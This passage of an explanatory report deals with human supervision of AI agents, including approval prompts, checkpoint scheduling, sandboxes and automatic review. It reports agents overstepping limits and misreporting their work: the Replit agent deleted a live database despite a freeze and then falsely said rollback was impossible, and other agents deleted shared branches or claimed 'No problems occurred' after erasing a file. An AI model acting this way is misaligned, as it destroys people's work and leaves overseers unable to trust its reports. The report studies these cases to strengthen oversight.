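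Participants avoided more manipulation when supervising an agent than when working alone, but they noticed less of it. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trick they hadn't noticed. Their attention also narrowed to whatever the agent selected. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." That person could judge whether the chosen product was acceptable, but not whether it was the best on the page.

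Supervising also took mental effort. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the page changed quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. Tang and colleagues argue that this effort left people with less attention for the web page, where the manipulation was.

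## What makes an agent's action easier to check?

A user who gets an explanation can check it, do the task alone, or accept the answer. Accepting takes the least effort, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if checking it is much easier than doing the task. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that this is why most experiments have found explanations of little use.

Most explanations describe how an AI system reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it most. That can help a developer debug the system, but it rarely helps a user judge whether the answer is right. A passage from a trusted source, by contrast, can settle a factual question by itself. Fok compares explanations that let users check an answer to solutions of certain hard mathematical problems. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no linked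 points match may require a very long search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link.

Fok sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation let people check the answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 showed no such benefit, and in the remaining three, people did better even without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but the results were already public when Fok sorted the tests, and some tests could have fit the other group.

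### Explanations that expose errors

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the principle in five experiments with 731 online workers. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the error.

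| Explanation | Over-reliance, compared with the suggestion alone |
| --- | --- |
| Highlighted route, small or medium maze | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route, large maze | Lower |
| Written directions ("left, up, right"), any maze | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route that turns blue after crossing a wall, large maze | Lower, at 0% |

Written directions don't help in a small maze, where finding the exit is about as easy as following the AI's route. They don't help in a large maze either, because the reader has to trace every turn.

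The 0% comes from 15 people, who saw about 45 wrong suggestions in total, so the true rate could be several percent. Software that can turn the route blue at a wall has already found the error, so it could reject the answer without a person checking it. Such a display is more useful when software can detect a fact but not judge whether it matters, for example when an agent has estimated a price it could not find.

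Participants also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This may not hold for people who approve an agent's actions at work, since an employer or customer often bears the loss. Developers can try to make errors easier to see no matter who bears the loss. But in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos notes that they have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some."

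### Explanations that only persuade

Explanations that are no easier to check than the task can make people worse at rejecting wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for a review or a short written argument for a logic question.

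On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted phrases that supported its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when a person wrote or selected them. On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer led people to accept more of its answers, whether right or wrong, so they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

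Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

The difference from the mazes makes sense because people needed only about 17 seconds to judge a whole review, so the highlighting could save them little time. The highlighting also has no visible flaw when the answer is wrong. A highlighted phrase can be full of praise even if the reviewer ends by telling readers not to buy the beer.

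An agent that tells the bookkeeper "I matched these by supplier and amount" gives this kind of explanation, which would read the same if the match were wrong. Showing the invoice and payment side by side is closer to the highlighted route, because the bookkeeper can see at once whether the amounts differ.

### Four approval prompts compared

A November 2026 experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives the clearest measurements of the benefits and drawbacks of better approval prompts. Each of the 80 participants used one of four prompts to make 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about harmful requests.

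The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The detailed prompt added the exact file, recipient and other settings. The log prompt also included the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order. The consequence prompt contained the same facts as the log prompt but organised them around the action's consequences.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
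| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Detailed | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Showing people more information reduced unsafe approvals but slowed their decisions. The exact details cut unsafe approvals by about 12 percentage points and added 7 seconds to decision time. The log cut them by another 11 points but added 15 more seconds. People who used the consequence prompt approved even fewer unsafe requests and decided about 5 seconds faster than people who read the log. They still took twice as long as people with a conventional prompt and reported a much higher workload.

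At the earlier figures of $60 an hour and a $500 loss, the consequence prompt is worth the extra 17 seconds it takes over the conventional prompt if at least 1 in about 550 actions is harmful. But people with the consequence prompt refused 7 more of the 120 legitimate requests. If each mistaken refusal costs $15, the threshold rises to about 1 in 130. The difference in refusals could be due to chance, but even a small increase matters when nearly all requests are harmless.

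### What the consequence prompt shows

Hossain and colleagues based the consequence prompt on four principles, which they illustrate with the invoice case. In that case, the agent is allowed to email report.csv to the auditor, but doing so would violate the user's instruction to share only summary totals.

The prompt begins by repeating the user's restriction word for word, so the bookkeeper doesn't have to remember it. This helps only if the user stated one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that an instruction such as "fix this bug" is too vague to settle borderline cases.

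Next, the prompt lists the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's paraphrase. The system checks again if any of these change after the user reviews them. Without that second check, a user could approve one file and the agent could send another.

The third principle is to show the pending action together with its history. The prompt shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the pending action would send it to the auditor, so the bookkeeper doesn't have to piece this together from the log. The bookkeeper decides whether the action breaks the restriction; the prompt doesn't label it a violation.

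Finally, users can check every part of the statement, because it links to the recorded steps that support it and the prompt shows when part of the record is missing. Without a way to check the statement, the bookkeeper would just be trusting a summary instead of the agent.

### How strong is the evidence?

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the evidence that organising them also helps is much weaker. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence prompt. The adjusted estimate favours the consequence prompt by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so there may be no difference between the two.

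Only 20 people used each prompt, and all participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. The researchers did not preregister their analysis. Half of the requests were harmful, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to daily use.

The consequence prompt also did not help when a violation depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either prompt. A single statement may leave out too much when data has passed through several files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a small diagram of where the data went.

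The experiment also assumed that the statements were correct. In a separate test without participants, the software that would produce them detected 107 of 120 violations. If it misses one, the user may see a clear and reassuring summary of a harmful action. Hossain and colleagues recommend a study that deliberately gives reviewers wrong summaries to test whether they notice. This risk should be taken seriously because the green ticks in the trace study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues may have raised people's confidence in wrong results.

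### Making users think first

Designers can also try to make people use the evidence they already have. A *cognitive forcing* design interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think before accepting the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. One design made them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

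When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who got its suggestion and explanation straight away followed it 64% of the time. With a forcing design, they followed it 48% of the time, and the share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. Forcing people to think undid only part of the harm from bad advice, since people with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time.

Forcing also seems to have made people reject some good advice. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing design and 56% without. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and people did much better on those with forcing, which implies that they did around 5 percentage points worse when the AI was right.

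Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On average, people wanted to use the system slightly less with forcing (3.62 out of 5) than without (3.78), but the difference was not statistically significant. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. With forcing, everyone got better at finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only people who enjoy demanding mental work also got significantly better at choosing both the ingredient and the best substitute.

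Cognitive forcing has not clearly reduced over-reliance on AI plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's assumptions did better than what-if questions, but did not significantly reduce over-reliance compared with no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who answered the questions about assumptions were less likely to judge the work correctly than people who got no questions. Participants rated the two sets of questions together as the most helpful, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance either, so designers can't rely on users' ratings to identify which prompts protect them.

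A newer idea is to have users predict an action before they approve it. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the security conference DEF CON in August 2026, describes a test in which users type what they expect the agent to do. The test compares their prediction with what the agent does, so a misleading description from the agent can't improve the score. It includes planted problems such as hidden changes to an action's settings and side effects the agent leaves out. Sabri has also built a prototype that questions users before they can approve a high-risk action, asking about what the action would change. If a compromised agent wrote these questions, it could steer the user away from the problem, and the project tests for this too.

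Neither method has published results yet. Sabri describes a pilot in high-school computer science classes but gives no catch rates or false block rates. Prediction should help most when an agent does something the user doesn't expect. It would help less in the invoice case, where the bookkeeper could correctly predict that the agent will email report.csv to the auditor without knowing what the file contains. It would be better to ask what is in the file, since the bookkeeper would need to open it to answer.

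### Facts that should not come from the agent

An agent may give a false account of its work because it doesn't know what it has done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* studied public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. People probably report the worst cases, so these shares don't describe ordinary use. They still suggest that more honest agents would solve only part of the problem, because an honest agent can't report an effect it hasn't noticed.

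An approval prompt should therefore take each fact from the source best placed to know it:

| What the user needs to know | Best source |
| --- | --- |
| What the user asked for and ruled out | The user's own words |
| Which tool, file and recipient the action involves | The software that carries out the action |
| Which files a command changed | The filesystem |
| Where a file's contents came from | A record of what the agent read and wrote |
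| Why the agent chose the action | The agent, with a label saying that this is its own account |

A record of where contents came from makes violations much easier to detect. When Hossain and colleagues removed it from their software, detection of violations that build up over several steps fell from 86% to 60%. But knowing the source isn't enough, because correct summary totals come from the same raw invoice rows that an agent could copy. The record also has to show whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

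Better records can help agents as well as users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a filesystem that lists what each command changed. Agents that could see this list noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so only the user could have recognised them as wrong.

A filesystem can list a command's effects only after the command has run, which is too late for an ordinary approval prompt. It can avoid this problem by holding the changes back until the user accepts them. An email attachment can be checked without a trial run because it already exists when the agent asks to send it. For example, if an agent asks a bookkeeper for approval to email report.csv, the prompt can show the first few rows of the file before the email is sent.

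## When should an agent stop and ask?

Even a clear approval prompt can come at the wrong time. If the bookkeeper's agent asks after every invoice, the bookkeeper has to keep stopping, and if it asks only at the end, the raw rows have already gone to the auditor. The agent could instead pause at a few checkpoints, chosen by how often each step goes wrong, how long a check takes and how much work a mistake spoils before someone finds it.

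### How people track down a mistake

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, eight participants supervised agents on five tasks, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing a cooking game. They checked every step of one task and only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, and one said a run that had gone far off course was a waste of time. Checking every step was no more popular. If that was required, one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

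Most participants dealt with mistakes in the same way:

1. **Confirm:** compare the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, go back and read through the steps until they find the first mistake.
3. **Correct:** tell the agent what to do differently.
4. **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

A late check leaves more steps to search for a mistake and more work to repeat. Checking after every step avoids this, but the user then has to confirm each one, even when nothing is wrong.

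### Calculating where to check

Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a formula for the time a task is expected to take. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(m) + K + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j, any of which could contain the first mistake. The symbols mean:

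- C is the time to confirm the work at the checkpoint.
- P is the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right, which is the product of their success chances.
- V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step j.
- F(m) is the chance that the first mistake is in step m.
- D(m) is the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m.
- K is the time to explain the correction.
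- R(m) is the time for the agent to redo steps m to j.

Confirming always takes the user time and effort. If there are no mistakes, only the rest of the task remains. If there are, the user finds and corrects the first one, waits for the agent to redo the work, and continues from the last good step.

The best checkpoint after step i is the j that makes T(i, j) smallest, which depends on V(j), the time needed after step j. The calculation therefore starts at the end of the task, where V is zero, and works backwards, so the best schedule from every later step is already known when it reaches step i.

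### A five-step example

In an example from the paper, an agent's five steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming the work, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. The time to explain a correction can be ignored, because someone has to correct each mistake no matter when they find it.

If the user has verified step 4, the only option is to check after step 5. That takes one unit, plus a 15% chance of inspecting the step, redoing it and checking again:

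V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4))

This gives V(4) = 1.53. From step 3, the user can check after step 4, for an expected 2.96 units, or wait until after step 5, for 2.39. Waiting is better, so V(3) = 2.39. Continuing backwards gives the full set of options, with the best choice in each row in bold:

| Last step verified | Check after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
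| None | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| Step 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| Step 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| Step 3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| Step 4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The agent should pause for a check after step 2 and again after step 5. The first two steps are the least reliable, so it makes sense to check them before building on them. The last three are reliable enough to check together. If the first check finds a mistake in step 2, only step 1 is verified, and the next check comes after step 3 instead of step 5.

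This schedule takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared calculated checkpoints with a single check at the end. Forty-eight participants each supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game. Thirty-nine (81%) preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred to check at the end and two had no preference.

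Checkpoints cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. They saved about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Participants also spent 38% less time on each confirmation because they had fewer steps to think about.

The comparison favours checkpoints because every task in it contained a mistake. Each participant did only one extra task without a mistake. When the agent gets everything right, additional checks can only add time. Based on the paper's success rates, the agent would have completed about a third of these tasks without a mistake, so the average saving would have been smaller than 13.54%.

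Those success rates match benchmark results from 2024, when agents completed about 30% of long tasks. Current agents are much more reliable. The method still works with new figures, but results in fewer checks. For a 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that it places a check after nearly every step when each step succeeds 70% of the time, and only one, at the end, when each succeeds 99% of the time.

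### Steps that cannot be undone

The formula minimises time but doesn't account for harm. If each step is 99% likely to be correct, about 15% of 16-step runs still contain a mistake, and under the recommended schedule the user finds it only after the last step. That is fine for a spreadsheet, which can be corrected, but not for an email that has already been sent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding factors other than time to the formula and requiring checks before high-stakes actions.

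Suppose step 5 in the example sends the email, and sending it with an undetected mistake from an earlier step causes a loss of L. For any stretch of work that includes an irreversible step s, the formula needs an extra term:

(1 − chance that steps i + 1 to s − 1 are all right) × L

After the check at step 2, there is a 23.5% chance that step 3 or 4 goes wrong, so waiting until after step 5 to check again risks an average loss of 0.235 × L. A check after step 4 takes one unit but saves some searching and redoing, so it adds only about 0.3 units overall. The extra check is therefore worthwhile once L exceeds about 1.3 units, and the checkpoints then move to after steps 2, 4 and 5. If a unit is 20 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour, 1.3 units is worth about 43 cents.

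The threshold is low because these steps often fail. If steps 3 and 4 each failed only once in 1,000 times, the threshold would be about 350 units, or $116. The check after step 4 can't catch a mistake in the email, such as a wrong address, so the user needs to see the finished message before the agent sends it.

The formula also assumes that a user who checks will notice any mistake. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, participants failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials. Some noticed the result was wrong but could not find where the problem began, because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

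Checkpoints are less valuable when users miss mistakes. If the user notices only half of the mistakes at the check after step 4, the check is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds about 4.6 units. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, the loss has to exceed about 22 units, or $7.

### Are users more careful with plans?

A user can also check the agent's plan before work starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which Anthropic presents as evidence that users examine plans more closely. That may be right, since a plan usually comes once per task, before the user has tired of answering dozens of prompts.

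But a plan also gives users more to disagree with. If a plan contains 16 separate choices, and users object to each one as rarely as they refuse a permission request, they will reject 39% of plans without being any more careful. People also tend to ask for plans when a task is large or uncertain, which makes disagreement more likely.

Users may reject a plan for reasons other than a mistake in it. When Felder and colleagues studied developers using the ordinary plan modes of two coding agents, 7 of 54 requests and comments corrected or added required behaviour, while 12 were about how the plan was presented. Rejection rates also differ between products. Felder and colleagues cite a coding tool called HULA, whose users approved 82% of plans.

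Researchers could test whether people pay more attention to plans than to approval prompts by showing half of users a dangerous step in a plan and the other half the same step in an approval prompt, then comparing how often each group catches it.

### Plausible plans that fail

People often trust a plan that will not work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

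The currency task required two transactions, but the agent's plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of the transactions. Between 80% and 89% of participants who could not edit this plan still trusted it to produce the right result.

The flaw was hard to see because the plan mentioned both transactions. Users had to remember from the tutorial how the agent would turn steps into actions to spot it. Users of a real agent can miss a flaw in the same way if they understand the plan but not how the software will carry it out.

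Some of the trust in flawed plans was justified. The agent completed one task, a credit card payment, 78% of the time with an imperfect plan and no help, so someone who expected that plan to work was usually right. He et al. still counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake.

The table gives the share of participants who ended up with a correct result:

| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
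| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set an alarm | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing helped a few people repair the currency plan, but it also led people to damage good plans. In the alarm task, people who could edit the plan did significantly worse. Checking the agent's actions helped most in the trip task, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Users could see the mismatch only after the agent had chosen. Even so, more than three-quarters of those who could correct the itinerary ended up with a wrong result.

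None of the differences in the overall averages was statistically significant, but involvement increased mental effort and lowered people's confidence. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so its success rates don't apply to current agents. The finding that people trust a tidy plan without seeing how it will fail depends less on the model, and the flaws in better models' plans may be even harder to spot.

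### Making plans easier to question

Some flaws can't be seen in the plan. A developer interviewed by Felder and colleagues described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded only in another team's wiki. Another said that some restrictions existed only "in someone's head". A reviewer who reads every line of such a plan can still miss the problem, because the plan doesn't include what the agent failed to look at.

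Waypoint, the tool that Felder and colleagues built, makes the agent list what it inspected, what it could not reach, its assumptions with the evidence for each, and the alternatives it rejected. Each stage ends with tests or other conditions that the work must meet. The developer can comment on any part or reject an assumption. One interviewee had learned to answer long series of prompts with "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". To avoid adding another series, Waypoint treats anything the developer leaves alone as accepted.

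In the November 2026 study, 16 developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests and comments | 54 | 83 |
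| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Developers' requirements that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time for the agent to carry out the plan | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |

Developers asked for more substantial changes with Waypoint, and the agents followed more of them. But Waypoint also instructed the agent to check its work against the plan and record the evidence, which ordinary plan modes did not do. Six of the seven requirements that agents ignored with ordinary plans were about testing, final checks or working in small stages. The improvement may be due more to these instructions than to better review by the developer.

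All 32 implementations passed the tests for the required features, as did 16 that agents produced without any plan. One implementation passed even though it left out the planned web and mobile changes, so the tests did not catch everything. Still, these results provide no evidence that plan review was necessary for these tasks.

The extra 9.8 minutes includes time the agent spent revising, so it overstates the developer's effort. If the developer waits throughout, the longer review has to save at least 9.8 minutes of later work to make up for the wait. To do that, Waypoint would have to prevent a 30-minute loss, like the one an interviewee had after skipping part of a plan, in about one task in three.

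Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan (3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4) but did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. The quiz had only three questions and 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The extra willingness is not evidence that developers understood the plan better, but it may still be reasonable, since a developer can judge a plan's scope and evidence without knowing all of the code.

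### When the agent has a question

Sometimes the agent needs information that only the user has. If a request for a quarterly report doesn't specify fiscal or calendar quarters, the agent can ask. The user can't answer such a question by reflexively clicking "approve", and an early answer can prevent a lot of wasted work.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how much the timing matters. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and gave it to the agent at different points in its work. The missing piece could be the goal, such as what to produce, or an input, such as which data to use. This table shows the success rates on two benchmarks, where success means that at least one of three attempts worked:

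| When the agent got the information | Goal, tool-use tasks | Input, tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair | Input, code repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

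On the tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as agents that knew it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone if they learned it 30% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should settle the goal within their first few actions and ask about inputs in the first half of the task.

The code-repair results support asking early, but they don't support such a strict deadline. Learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. On a third benchmark, which used office tasks, agents failed so often that timing made little difference.

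Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask questions whenever they chose, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, too late to settle the goal with little wasted work. Newer models have replaced all three and may ask at better times.

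Asking more often did not guarantee better results. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%, though the models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to their questions. An agent also has to recognise that it is missing something. In the invoice case, the planted instruction told the agent what to do, so it had no reason to ask.

### Several agents and one person

A question that helps one agent can delay another if the same person supervises both. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can ask the user, search existing records for the answer, or work on other parts of the task. In one example, an agent buying supplies doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time.

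An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner than one without. Suppose an agent needs information that a manager could provide but that might also be in old orders. If it also has prices to calculate, it can do that while it waits for the manager's reply, whereas searching the orders would delay that work. If it has nothing else to do, it may as well search first. In one numerical example, the records contain the answer half the time and the manager is available half the time. When the agent has one more piece of independent work, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, even though the agent follows the best policy in both cases.

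While it waits, the agent can keep searching and withdraw its question if it finds the answer. Another search is worth its cost if:

chance of success × (cost of the user's answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of the search

Each failed search makes success less likely, so the agent eventually stops searching and waits.

Which question a user should answer first depends on what the other agents need. Suppose one agent has an urgent question whose answer is probably in the records, and another has a less urgent question whose answer probably isn't. With only these two, the user should answer the urgent one first. If a third agent has a question that only the user can answer, it can be better to start with the second agent's question, because the first agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the user free for the third.

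In 864 simulated cases, a method that accounts for these conflicts had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. But the model assumes that users always answer correctly and that every interruption has the same cost. It also leaves out Anthropic's finding that attention falls over a session, which would make unnecessary questions more costly than they are in the model.

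### Checking while the agent works

Users can also review decisions while the agent is still running. In the checkpoint experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the agent's work took up 78% of the task time. A check that fits into this time need not make the task longer.

The side chat that Pu and colleagues built lets a user ask about an agent's choices or prepare a correction without stopping the run. While an agent builds an app for planning a shared meal, for example, the side chat might list the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes, which the user can then question or correct.

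The waits in their experiment typically lasted a little over a minute. When participants had the side chat, they spent 13% of that time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. Six of the 16 discovered unwanted decisions before the agent had finished. One realised partway through that the agent was building the wrong kind of game. This participant said that without the side chat, they had understood what the agent was doing only when they saw the finished screen.

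Participants rated mental demand at 5 out of 7 with the side chat and 2.5 without it. They liked suggestions about what the agent was doing at that moment, but found it tiring to think several steps ahead. One designer did not find questions about an algorithm useful and wanted to know where the agent got its fonts and spacing. Pu and colleagues did not measure whether the finished work had fewer mistakes.

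Reviewing during a run suits work that the user can undo, because the agent keeps going while the user reads. The agent would still have to stop before sending the email, because otherwise it might send it before the bookkeeper reached the relevant item on the list.

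## Which actions need a person's approval, and which can be left to automatic checks?

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, but it still had the access it needed to change live data. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself.

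Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning mode in which the agent can't change the code. These changes limit what the agent can damage or make the damage easier to repair, but none of them adds an approval prompt.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent selected branches on the shared server by a pattern in their names and deleted them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. A third, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without knowing whose it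 was.

### What made these actions dangerous

Some of these actions were hard or impossible to reverse. Lemkin's data turned out to be recoverable, but he could easily have believed the agent and given up. An undo feature protects users only if they know about it and find the damage in time.

The actions also reached beyond the user's own work. Deleting a branch from a shared server, unlike deleting it on one's own machine, can destroy the work of colleagues who never chose to use the agent.

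The user had also never authorized the agent to take these actions. The instruction "Clean up old branches" sets a goal but doesn't specify which branches the agent may delete or where. In the Replit case, the user had forbidden the action.

An action with only one of these features is often harmless. Overwriting a scratch file is irreversible, but nobody minds. Adding a new branch to a shared server reaches other people, but anyone can remove it. Deleting shared branches on a guess has all three features, and the harm from a mistake can far outweigh the few seconds a check would take.

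### A rule for sorting actions

Four questions, asked in order, sort most actions:

1. Would any ordinary task need this action? If not, the software should refuse it every time.
2. Does it change anything or send anything out? If it does neither, the agent can go ahead.
3. Can software keep the effects within the user's own work and undo them? If so, the agent can go ahead and the user can look at the result later.
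4. Do the user's own words settle whether the agent may do it, and would a mistake be affordable? If so, an automatic reviewer can compare the action with the request.

Everything else goes to a person.

| Who or what decides | Coding agent | Personal agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody: the action is free | Search the code | Compare prices |
| Nobody: the user can undo it | Edit a project file, run tests in isolation | Draft a reply, fill a shopping cart |
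| Automatic reviewer | Fetch a web page, upload a new branch | Send a meeting time to a colleague the user named |
| A person | Change a live database, delete shared branches | Buy something, send private information |
| Nobody: the software refuses | Send the firm's passwords to an outside site | Gamble with the user's money |

The fourth question is the hardest to apply. An automatic reviewer can detect that "cancel my job" doesn't name a job, but it can't determine which job the user meant. The user can answer that in seconds. A person should also approve actions that could cause a very large loss, provided these are rare enough that the person still reads each prompt. If they come up 50 times a day, the person will probably stop reading, so it's better to change what the agent can access.

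### Confinement and undo

A *sandbox* limits the files and network connections an agent can use. *Agent approvals & security* explains that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with network access off and can usually change only the current project folder. Codex has to ask before it goes beyond these limits.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of automatic review inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. Instead, an automatic reviewer judged them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

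The sandbox therefore removed 93% of the possible interruptions before any model had to judge an action. A sandbox has an advantage over review because, when it works properly, it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the danger. After Anthropic published its results in August, Willison said he was more inclined to find ways of running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Confinement takes effort to set up, though. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Sorting websites in advance can reduce this work. OpenAI lets its internal agents reach the websites they are expected to need, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

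A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may do harm there that their reviewer never sees. The user therefore needs a way to restore whatever the agent can change. Programmers usually have version control, which stores earlier versions of a project, but it protects only the changes they have saved to it. Before running a command that would discard unsaved changes, Claude Code now checks whether there are any and passes the result to its automatic reviewer.

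### A coding task

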